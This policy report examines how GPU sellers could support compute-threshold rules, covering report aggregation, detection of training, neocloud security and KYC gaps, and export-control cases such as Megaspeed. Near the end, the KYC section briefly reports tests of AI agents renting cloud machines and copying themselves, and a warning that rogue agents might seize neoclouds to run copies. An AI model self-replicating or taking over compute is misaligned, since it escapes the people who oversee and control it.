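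This can happen even if a developer isn't hiding anything. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and a shortage of chips gives any large buyer a reason to use several suppliers. The government could lower the threshold for each seller to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but a developer that split its computing equally among ten sellers would still fall below it at each one. The lower threshold would also cover customers that use that much at one seller and nothing anywhere else.

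The alternative is to apply the threshold to the customer's total across sellers. This requires the sellers to identify the customer in the same way, but one contract may name the parent company, another a subsidiary and a third a broker. Banks and their regulators identify companies by a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, and compute sellers could use it together with the name of the ultimate parent. When a sale goes through a broker, the broker has to supply the end user's code.

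The reports also have to use the same units. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours, noting the chip type and kind of work for each entry, and discusses how to add up different chips. The plan concerns the companies' own records, but sellers could also report chip-hours by chip type. Whoever receives the reports could then convert everything to FLOP with one assumption about utilization. If sellers did the conversion themselves, one might assume 30 percent utilization and another 50, and their totals would not be comparable. Operators and resellers would also need to use the same machine identifiers in their reports, so that no machine is counted twice.

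Finally, someone has to combine the sellers' counts. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended that providers share information on customers approaching the threshold. They suggested using private set intersection, which lets companies compare customer lists and learn only which entries match. A provider would learn that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere, but nothing about its rivals' other customers. For regional totals, they preferred that companies report only to the government, to limit the antitrust risk. A government office that receives every report can also add them up, whereas a matching system would need an extra step to produce a total.

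*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also identifies coordination among providers as the main difficulty, finding it harder than controls at any one provider. It rates the use of data that providers already hold as highly feasible.

How well the addition works depends on the floor below which a seller reports nothing and on how often sellers report. With a floor of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to be spread over more than 100 sellers before every share fell below it. But a customer reaches that floor by running 325 H100s for 90 days, which costs about $1.5 million at $2.20 per GPU-hour, so sellers would have to report on many ordinary businesses. Heim and Egan proposed collecting regional totals every six months to spot trends. A 90-day run could start and finish between two such reports, so a government that wanted to know about a run in progress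 would need them monthly or even weekly.

The office that adds up the reports would still have a total for each customer, not for each model. It would know whom to ask, but it would need other information to tell whether the customer was training a model.

### Telling training from other work

Training and inference (running a finished model) leave different physical traces. In both, the chips pass data forward through the model to get an answer. In training, they then work backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. When many chips train one model, they also stop at regular intervals to share results.

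Earlier research on this looked promising but not good enough for enforcement. Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that reached 95 percent accuracy on a large set of computing records from MIT. They warned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5 percent error rate could be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine routine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. These readings don't expose the customer's code or data. The researchers collected 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine GPU models. Their classifier identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the samples that were not training.

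Even a 3 percent false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones when training is rare. If a provider checked one sample from each of 1,000 customers and only 20 were training, it would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 29. Longer observation should reduce the errors, since the main result relied on samples of only 30 seconds. Checking only customers with enough chips for a large run, as Heim and colleagues recommended, and comparing the readings with those customers' declarations would help even more.

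The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight GPUs, far from the tens of thousands in a frontier run. They found training easier to recognize on several GPUs than on one, which is encouraging for large clusters but doesn't replace testing on them. They also assume that the provider controls the machine's main operating system, which fits a managed cluster well. On bare metal the customer controls it, so the provider can't rely on the readings without some protected way of collecting them.

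Two other studies measured power from outside the computer, which could help a regulator that does not trust the operator. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The method has worked on a single chip, but nobody has shown that it works across a data center. An inspector with physical access to the hardware might use it for spot checks.

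*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) comes closest of these studies to a landlord's position, because it examines what a meter for the whole facility could show. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations where no one tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, but ordinary electricity billing uses readings many minutes apart, so most landlords would need new equipment.

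These results come from simulated power data, and the simulated building devoted 90 percent of its peak power to one main job. Power data from a building with many tenants would be harder to interpret. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector, so an alarm would justify questioning the tenant but would not prove that the tenant was training a model.

Even a classifier that labels every machine correctly could leave out most of the compute that went into a model if the rule's definition of training excludes inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, and the developer uses their scores to update it. The machines that produce the answers are doing inference. In one such run by the company Prime Intellect, these machines used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized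 training over the internet scale?* (2025).

### Training across several sites

Developers used to need one very large site for a big training run, which made the run easy to find. Some can now spread a run across several sites. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in several data centers, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports, and Microsoft had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its own data centers. *Multicluster training* quotes a Microsoft executive who put the capacity of the company's AI network at up to 400 terabits. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded that a 10-gigawatt run could work across 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber network.

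Those examples involve companies that can pay for dedicated connections. Newer methods need much less bandwidth. Normally, every site would share its results after each small batch of data. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site process many batches before combining its results with the others'. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version that the company used to train a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centers can provide. In a simulation with eight data centers, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

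Twelve billion parameters is small for a 2026 model, so this doesn't show that a frontier run would work as well over such links. But the result matters in a market with many sellers, because a developer that rents from several neoclouds will seldom have a private fiber network connecting them. The method also worked with two generations of chips in one run, so the clusters don't have to match.

Training over the public internet, on machines with many different owners, is much further behind. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest such runs at between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time. These runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubted that these projects could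 gather enough chips this decade. Spreading a run from one group of machines to eight also had about the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

For a rule on large training runs, a few substantial clusters at different companies are therefore a greater concern at present than a group of small marketplace machines. A company that owns all the sites can add up their compute itself, and US export rules call such sites "linked data centers". When the sites belong to different sellers, a provider might notice heavy traffic to another company's cluster, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that detecting the whole run would be hard without shared information.

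Single sites have grown very large. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 data center has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, it could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three days. A developer with access to a site like that has little technical need to split a run of this size, though it may have other reasons to use several suppliers.

### Whether 10<sup>26</sup> is the right line

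A perfect count is of little use if the models that matter fall below the threshold. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had usually been too high.

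The figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10<sup>26</sup>. The disclosure also covers only one company. Still, a rule requiring reports on single runs above 10<sup>26</sup> would have missed most of the year's releases from a leading lab, even if sellers had cooperated better.

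One reason is that developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing. Another is that training compute has become a worse measure of a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, once accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now rely more on other methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. The new model's compute total may not include the compute used to train the stronger model.

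Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> would catch more of these models. But a 90-day run on 3,250 H100s would then be enough to reach it, and many more sellers can supply that many chips. Epoch AI has found that a fixed threshold covers more and more models as training runs grow, so the authorities would have to either handle a rising number of reports or keep raising the threshold. If they raise it to save work, they may again miss capable models that needed little compute.

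How much a missed model or a false alarm matters depends on what crossing the compute threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that the threshold should be only a first filter, used to decide where to look more closely, and that regulators should update it and combine it with other measures. Under such a scheme, a missed model does less harm if the regulator has other ways to find it, and a customer wrongly flagged has to answer some questions but keeps its access to chips.

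Sellers are also better placed to apply a different filter, a threshold on the total number of chips a customer rents at one time. It would identify a lab the size of OpenAI however little compute the lab put into each model. OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were enough for 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under two days. Sellers could apply the threshold without guessing utilization or separating one job from another, though somebody would still have to add up the figures from different sellers. It would also cover companies that only run finished models for the public, and it would miss a small developer that trained a strong model with little compute.

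Once a regulator has identified the lab, the lab can answer questions that its suppliers can't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing among activities, and describes plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. A seller could help check the total amount of computing behind such a report, but if it rents out bare metal, it could say much less about how the lab divides that computing.

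Some proposals would leave sellers with even less to check. Kaplan's article responds to a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that labs set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Loss reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but none of what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Measuring it requires running the model on a set of text, and a company that rents out the chips normally has no access to the model.

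## How carefully smaller sellers check buyers and secure machines

A seller's count of the chips and hours a customer uses helps a regulator only if the customer's name is real and outsiders can't break into the machines. People who call smaller sellers weak links tend to assume that they are worse than hyperscalers at both checking customers and securing machines. Outside testers have examined security at dozens of neoclouds. There is much less evidence about customer checks, which nobody appears to have audited across the sector.

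### The ClusterMAX ratings

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry to investors and chip buyers, publishes ClusterMAX, the broadest comparison of GPU sellers. For the November 2025 edition, Nanos and colleagues reviewed 84 providers, including hyperscalers, neoclouds, brokers and marketplaces. They interviewed more than 140 customers and sent providers a list of criteria in advance. Where they could get access, they spent about five days testing the machines, timing downloads, measuring the connections between chips and running small training jobs.

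Thirty-seven providers earned a medal, from Platinum down to Bronze. The testers didn't recommend the rest, which either failed a basic requirement or had nothing available to test.

Three neoclouds, Crusoe, Fluidstack and Nebius, were rated Gold in that edition, while Amazon and Google were rated Silver. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) moved Google up to Gold and Crusoe down to Bronze, and listed Fluidstack as unavailable. Microsoft's Azure fell to Silver, level with Lambda, and Nebius joined CoreWeave in Platinum. In both editions, neoclouds held the top places and many of the lowest ones, so a provider's category is a poor predictor of its rating.

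Only 19 of the 77 providers in the September 2026 edition earned a medal. The testers had raised their standards, so the low count doesn't show that the sector got worse. They also ranked only managed clusters, so the newer results are weak evidence about marketplaces that rent out single machines.

A more basic limitation is that ClusterMAX mainly measures how well a provider serves its customers. Security is one of ten categories, alongside others such as storage, price and reliability. The security questions in the 2025 list covered certificates, software updates and the separation of customers from one another, but not how a provider finds out who its customers are.

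A strict identity check could count against a provider, since the testers also judged how easy it was to get started. At E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, they complained of an "aggressive KYC" procedure that a regulator might have rated well. They called E2E their worst experience overall, though their main complaint was a bill of more than $7,000 for a cluster that never started.

### Security certificates

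The ratings give some evidence of whether sellers have formal security procedures. ClusterMAX requires at least one of two common credentials, a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls, either on one date (Type I) or over a period of months (Type II). ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it. Neither credential requires a cloud company to verify who its customers are or what they use the chips for.

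In the 2025 edition, Nanos and colleagues described 23 providers as "underperforming" and faulted at least 11 of them for having no such credential or not making one public. The proportion is high partly because a provider without a credential couldn't earn a medal. A fairer comparison includes the 37 medal winners, which brings the share without a public credential to 11 in 60, or a little under a fifth. The share could well be higher among the 125 companies that SemiAnalysis was tracking but had not reviewed.

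At least six of the 11 were brokers, marketplaces or similar networks that sold access to other companies' machines. This supports the weak-link claim more for intermediaries than for neoclouds. Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, has ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II report.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain the missing certificates. WhiteFiber, one of the 11, raised about $150 million on the stock market in August 2025. Together with its parent company, it was worth nearly $1 billion, far more than an audit costs. The testers thought a basic SOC 2 report and some software fixes would earn it a Bronze medal.

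Customers seem to have more influence. Hydra Host, a marketplace, lost some business with Fortune 500 companies because it had no certificate, and was working toward a SOC 2 report. Corvex, a small neocloud that serves US government agencies, listed SOC 2, several ISO certificates and FedRAMP, the federal security authorization for cloud services. Small sellers can evidently obtain these credentials when customers insist on them. But while buyers want their own data to be safe, they have much less reason to ask how carefully the seller vets its other customers.

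SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* puts three established companies, OVHcloud, Hetzner and Akamai, in its lowest tier. The testers' main complaint was that they didn't offer the latest data-center GPUs, so a place in that tier doesn't mean a company is careless.

### What testers found on the machines

A certificate shows that an auditor reviewed a company's procedures, but it doesn't guarantee that staff have set up every machine correctly. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) looked for known weaknesses on 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026.

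The testers found some serious failures to keep customers apart. At one provider, a chain of mistakes would have let one customer take control of another's machines. The testers demonstrated this on a second account of their own. At another provider, a monitoring system gave them access to activity records for every customer, including banks, research institutions and the country's national intelligence agency. They did this with published information about known flaws and did not need to discover new ones.

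The exposed records also included data on "tenants of tenants", the customers of resellers that used the provider's GPUs. An operator may therefore know more about a reseller's customers than its contract with the reseller suggests. That information wouldn't necessarily include verified names, but it could help an investigator who already knew what to look for.

The same case suggests that KYC itself creates a risk. A seller that collects passports and ownership records has to protect them, and a provider that exposes its customers' activity might expose those documents too. Rules that require sellers to collect more information would increase the harm that weak security can do.

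Earlier tests had found similar problems. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) reported in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that they could see all other customers' machines on the network at two providers, FPT in Vietnam and Ori in Britain. In the 2025 tests, they had used a publicly known flaw to break out of their assigned space at more than a dozen providers that had not installed Nvidia's fix.

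These examples show that the failures happen, but not how common they are among neoclouds. The testers chose which providers to examine and didn't have equally detailed results for every hyperscaler. Azure failed a check for an up-to-date Nvidia driver. But in another comparison, it did better than an unnamed Bronze provider that failed all four checks.

One visible advantage of hyperscalers is that some pay outside researchers who report security flaws. Microsoft and Google offer top rewards above $100,000. Together was the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues knew to have a paid program. But these programs are voluntary even for the largest companies, and Amazon and Oracle do not pay for reports, according to the testers.

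An issue brief from the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington research organization, warns that newer AI clouds may have less mature security teams than hyperscalers. It also warns that large providers don't fully disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers. Microsoft and Google agreed in 2024 to publish the critical ones, but each company decides which flaws are critical. The public record may therefore make hyperscalers look better than they are, and a series of articles about neoclouds' mistakes may make neoclouds look unusually bad.

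Providers often improved their security after testers checked it. After receiving the criteria in August 2025, several hurried to repair critical flaws the testers had just told them about. In 2026, every provider either confirmed in writing that it had fixed the problems or let the testers verify the repair. One did so within a week, while another needed reminders over several months. When companies ignored the findings or became hostile, the testers told the companies' customers and investors, which proved effective.

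This suggests that many of these companies could do the work but had lacked a strong enough reason. The testers' pressure worked because customers and investors stood to lose money from poor security. A regulator couldn't count on the same pressure to improve identity checks, because a customer loses nothing when its provider accepts someone else's false name.

The research firm Omdia's 2026 audit of 50 neoclouds found other weaknesses, according to BizTechReports' *Neoclouds Not Ready for AI Networking* (2026). Of the companies audited, 43 percent were trying to hire network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps. More than a third minimized their liability in contracts, and one in five relied on a single company to carry its internet traffic.

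Omdia measured networks and did not examine customer checks. Its staffing figure is still relevant, because a company short of security specialists may have trouble investigating a suspicious account. But Omdia's result includes no comparison with hyperscalers, and a fast-growing company may have vacancies even if its existing team is good. The head of Civo, a rival cloud company, complained more broadly in Computer Weekly's *Weighing up the enterprise risks of neocloud providers* that some neoclouds have plenty of capital but little experience of running cloud services.

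### What a new customer has to show

Nanos and colleagues estimated in 2025 that long-term contracts between companies made up more than 90 percent of GPU rentals by volume, with the buyer typically paying a quarter of the price up front. A seller in such a deal has commercial reasons to learn who the buyer is and whether it can pay for several years. But a credit check can't replace a know-your-customer (KYC) check, because a well-funded shell company could pay on time while hiding the real user.

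The remaining sales are smaller, but buyers can more easily complete them without speaking to anyone. The ClusterMAX testers approached many sellers as prospective customers, so their experiences partly show the obstacles a new customer faces.

| Seller | Kind of business | What the testers encountered |
|---|---|---|
| E2E Networks | Indian cloud company | An identity check before the first login |
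| Core42 | Neocloud based in the United Arab Emirates | A ban on renting capacity at its Emirati sites to anyone outside the country |
| Nvidia DGX Cloud | Cloud service from the chip maker | Two calls with Nvidia staff, in separate weeks |
| Aethir | Network that combines many owners' chips | A form to fill in before buying |
| Hydra Host | Marketplace | A week's payment in advance |
| Hyperbolic | Marketplace | A choice of card, bank transfer or cryptocurrency |

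Only E2E's check and Core42's ban clearly depended on the customer's identity or location. The other obstacles may discourage a casual buyer, but a determined one could pay a week in advance or fill in a form under a false name. At Hyperbolic, an H100 machine was ready less than 25 seconds after the testers ordered it, so probably no one reviewed the order.

Hyperscalers also sell to strangers online. Customers normally give an email address, a phone number and a payment card to open an Amazon Web Services account. Amazon's standard agreement requires them to promise that they are not subject to sanctions. Amazon can close an account if the promise is false, but a dishonest customer can still accept the terms.

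Amazon's quotas are a more useful safeguard. A new account usually can't rent the most powerful GPU machines until the customer asks for a higher limit, which gives Amazon a chance to ask questions. Amazon also uses quotas to manage scarce machines and prevent unexpected bills, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean anyone has investigated the customer.

Among the smaller sellers, CoreWeave sells mainly through negotiated contracts. Lambda also negotiates large contracts, but lets customers rent machines online with a payment card. RunPod and Vast.ai, which both earned Bronze in 2025, are easier to join because a customer can open an account with an email address and buy credit with a card or cryptocurrency. Unless it is stolen, a card links the account to someone a bank has identified, while a cryptocurrency payment may not.

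RunPod has limited new accounts by default to spending $80 an hour, with more available on request. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 32 H100s. Running them for 90 days at 40 percent utilization would give

32 × 3.08 × 10<sup>21</sup> ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations,

or about a thousandth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. A limit like this is a reasonable protection against one anonymous customer training a very large model. It does much less to stop someone from running a finished model, which can take only a few chips, or from opening several accounts.

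Akash, a decentralized network, relies even less on accounts. Renters can pay from a cryptocurrency wallet, and no central company has to approve them. But the ClusterMAX testers couldn't get any H100s or H200s there in 2025, and they had trouble getting top chips from several other marketplaces too. The sellers that asked buyers the fewest questions often had little of the hardware a large developer would want, although someone with a smaller job might still find enough.

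When a sale goes through several intermediaries, it can be unclear who is responsible for checking the buyer. The testers rented two H100s through the broker Dstack, which got them from Vast.ai, which got them from a provider apparently in Thailand. They already had credit with Dstack and could connect within five minutes. They couldn't tell how many companies stood between them and the machines, or which one was responsible for security. If Dstack didn't verify a customer, the companies further down the chain might have no name to check. Restricted users have exploited longer chains of intermediaries.

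Some intermediaries already know their customers. Andromeda began as a computing cluster for start-ups backed by the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and later obtained capacity for them from several neoclouds. A start-up's investors probably know its founders and plans better than Amazon knows a customer who signed up with a card. A broker like this could improve a neocloud's knowledge of the end user if it passed the information on.

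Published terms and sign-up pages don't show everything a seller does. A company might check every new name against a sanctions list, or watch for several accounts that use the same card, without telling the customer. CoreWeave warns investors in its filings that it could be penalized for violating export-control or sanctions law, but such warnings are common among technology companies and don't show how well its checks work.

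A proper audit would place similar orders with hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, and record which ones asked for identity documents, verified the buyer's owners and noticed false answers. SemiAnalysis has shown that outsiders can test dozens of sellers within a few months. Testing customer checks would require a different method from the one SemiAnalysis used, because providers know the firm and have an interest in giving its staff access.

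Such an audit would soon have to include AI agents as customers. In early 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that agents could rent cloud machines in simulated tests but struggled to pass identity checks. By the end of that year, it reported that newer models were much better at the tasks involved in copying themselves to new machines. Models have improved considerably since then, so a seller shouldn't assume that asking for identity documents will stop an agent.

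An agent could also avoid the sign-up page by breaking in. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned in September 2026 that rogue agents would try to take over neoclouds to run more copies of themselves. The repairs that the ClusterMAX testers demanded would help prevent such break-ins, but better identity checks would not.

### Small companies or missing obligations

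A new legal duty should do more good if small companies skip checks because nobody requires them than if they can't afford to do them. The available evidence doesn't settle which reason matters more, but a few cases help to tell them apart.

E2E Networks is far smaller than Amazon, yet it had the strictest online identity check that the ClusterMAX testers described, probably because of Indian law. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency has required cloud providers to record customers' verified names and addresses, along with their reasons for renting, and to keep the information for at least five years. A company of E2E's size can evidently carry out a check that many wealthier companies elsewhere omit. The case doesn't show how well the check catches a customer with forged papers, or a genuine company acting for someone else.

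Core42 limited who could use its advanced Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates so strictly that it turned away SemiAnalysis. Shipping those chips there required a US export license, and the license conditions may well have been the reason for the limits. But Core42 belongs to G42, a large Emirati technology group with state connections, so the case is better evidence of what a well-funded neocloud will do under pressure than of what a small marketplace could manage.

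Sanctions law already applies to US companies of every size, but generally leaves them to decide how to check their customers. A small company can therefore have the same duty as Amazon but check its customers much more crudely. It may ask them to tick a box, while a larger company pays for screening software and staff to investigate possible matches. A rule that specified the steps would remove some of that difference, though each company would still need someone to carry them out.

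The cost of checking buyers is probably hardest on marketplaces. A neocloud with twenty customers on long contracts can have a lawyer examine each one for a tiny fraction of what the deals are worth. A marketplace may have thousands of customers who each spend a few dollars. It can pay another company to check identity documents automatically, as many online financial services do, but that is much less likely to uncover a shell company than a careful investigation of who owns the customer.

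## Cases in which restricted users rented chips through intermediaries

Until BIS issued its new rule in November 2026, US export controls restricted buying advanced AI chips much more than renting them. Since October 2023, a seller has needed a license to ship the most advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. But the rules generally didn't count using a chip over the internet as an export, so a Chinese lab could still rent those chips in Malaysia, unless the work was for uses such as weapons or military intelligence.

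Before then, neither a Chinese company that rented restricted chips abroad nor its supplier was necessarily breaking any rule. In most known cases, journalists uncovered a legal deal.

### Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary

The largest and most disputed case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its Malaysian subsidiary soon acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an October 2025 New York Times investigation reprinted by World Trade Scanner. A later count based on Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, reported by Thairath Online, put Megaspeed's imports at around 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion.

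Reuters then reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They totaled $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The total includes loans, deposits and overlapping amendments, so it is much larger than Megaspeed's actual sales. Some of the biggest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which rented computing power from Megaspeed.

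The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the individual contracts in the chain. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered servers from Aivres Systems, a California manufacturer with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. Megaspeed companies also signed agreements for space with several data-center landlords, including one for 96 megawatts in Malaysia.

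Some of the hardware orders closely match what Apex agreed to rent. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, and an Apex agreement covers 2,248 "computing modules". In July 2025, Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules built around Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $3.2 million each, these were almost certainly full racks of 72 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at about 2.5 petaflops (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) for 16-bit numbers, so the order would supply

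249 × 72 × 2.5 = 44,820 petaflops.

A supplementary agreement with Apex adds exactly 44,820 petaflops. Megaspeed therefore seems to have ordered these machines for one known customer. At 40 percent utilization, they could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 65 days.

Apex also appears to have helped pay for the hardware. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system. That is slightly more than Speedmatrix later recorded paying Aivres for each GB300 module. Large customers often pay in advance, but a quarter of the contract price is more typical than the full cost of the machines.

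*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that Speedmatrix had also pledged specified equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex.

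How the machines are financed and used matters legally because the 2023 rules covered chips that someone else acquired on a Chinese company's behalf. If a customer funds the machines, holds security over them and is their only user, the arrangement looks a lot like a purchase. But lenders also take security over machines they don't own, and a customer that has paid billions in advance has good reason to want protection. Reuters could not establish which of the recorded deals went ahead, who ultimately used the machines, or whether Megaspeed had any licenses it needed.

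US officials were investigating before the case became public. In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents and Singaporean police jointly inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

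Speedmatrix ordered the 249 GB300 modules a month after Nvidia's decision. It placed the order with Aivres, so Nvidia's own list would have stopped it only if Aivres also applied the list or Nvidia asked Aivres who its customers were. It is not known whether Aivres delivered the machines. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related firms, including Apex, to the Entity List (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). American companies now need a license to supply them and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which quotes the rule.

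Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke its laws. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore had earlier questioned the company's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips. Megaspeed says it complied with export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

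A GB300 rack found in China also raised the possibility of smuggling, which would be illegal whatever the rules on renting. The Business Times (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, reports that the rack was at a data center linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced it to the server maker Gigabyte. The company that pledged the rack for a loan described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business. Megaspeed's largest recorded orders were with Aivres, not Gigabyte, so the rack is not good evidence that Megaspeed sent its own machines to China.

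Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant, Tom's Hardware reports. Bridge was trying to raise about $6 billion for expansion at the time and had to consider its investors.

### INF Tech in Indonesia

The Shanghai start-up that Tan describes is INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and science. The Wall Street Journal traced the company's chips in November 2025. Nvidia had supplied them to Aivres, which also appears in Megaspeed's records. Aivres sold 32 racks for about $100 million to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, which installed them in Jakarta and rented them to INF Tech. Each rack holds 72 chips, which gives Tan's total of about 2,300.

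The newspaper reported that Indosat had INF Tech lined up as the customer when it bought the machines, so Indosat knew who would use the chips before it owned them. The arrangement broke no rule, because Indosat was Indonesian and could buy the chips without a license, and INF Tech could rent them as long as it did no military intelligence or weapons work.

That condition is hard for a company like Indosat to check. It could ask INF Tech about its plans and investigate its ownership, but it would need access to the start-up's code and data to find out whether a model for drug research was also being used for military work. A KYC check would have produced a correct name and a plausible purpose, which Indosat already had.

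### Tencent in Japan and ByteDance in Malaysia

Datasection was a Japanese marketing-data company until it became a neocloud. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese technology company Tencent had secured access to most of Datasection's roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips, beginning with a site in Osaka, under contracts worth more than $1.2 billion. Tencent rented the chips through a third party, and the newspaper cited people familiar with the deal in identifying Tencent as the user.

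As a listed company, Datasection had to tell shareholders about contracts this large, but it didn't have to name Tencent. Datasection probably knew that Tencent would use the chips, since few companies would buy that many machines for a single customer without finding out who was behind the order. An investor who read only Datasection's announcements could not have inferred this.

Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre* describes Datasection's plans for a site near Bangkok dedicated to another customer, which is based in the US. Knowing where a customer is based may not be enough to apply an export rule that depends on where its parent company is. Apex, for example, is a Singapore-based customer that belongs to Alibaba.

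ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has used data centers in Malaysia for several years. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there through Aolani Cloud, a little-known Southeast Asian company. Aolani would buy the machines, again from Aivres, for more than $2.5 billion. It would own the chips and know that ByteDance was using them. The article did not establish how many of the chips Aolani had installed.

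The server supplier Aivres appears in three of these chains, those of Megaspeed, INF Tech and ByteDance. A government looking for large offshore rentals before November 2026 might have learned more from Aivres than from a survey of dozens of neoclouds, because Aivres would know where the machines were going, though not necessarily who would log in to them.

### Chinese customers of Amazon and Oracle

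Chinese users have also reached restricted chips through much larger American companies. In procurement documents that Reuters reported on in August 2024, Shenzhen University recorded spending 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules barred the sale of these chips to China but not their rental.

The university bought its Amazon account through a Chinese reseller called Yunda Technology. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American chips or AI services through the cloud. Four of them named Amazon as the provider, and all four went through Chinese intermediaries. Amazon said it complied with US law. The documents don't show whether Amazon knew that the university was using the account.

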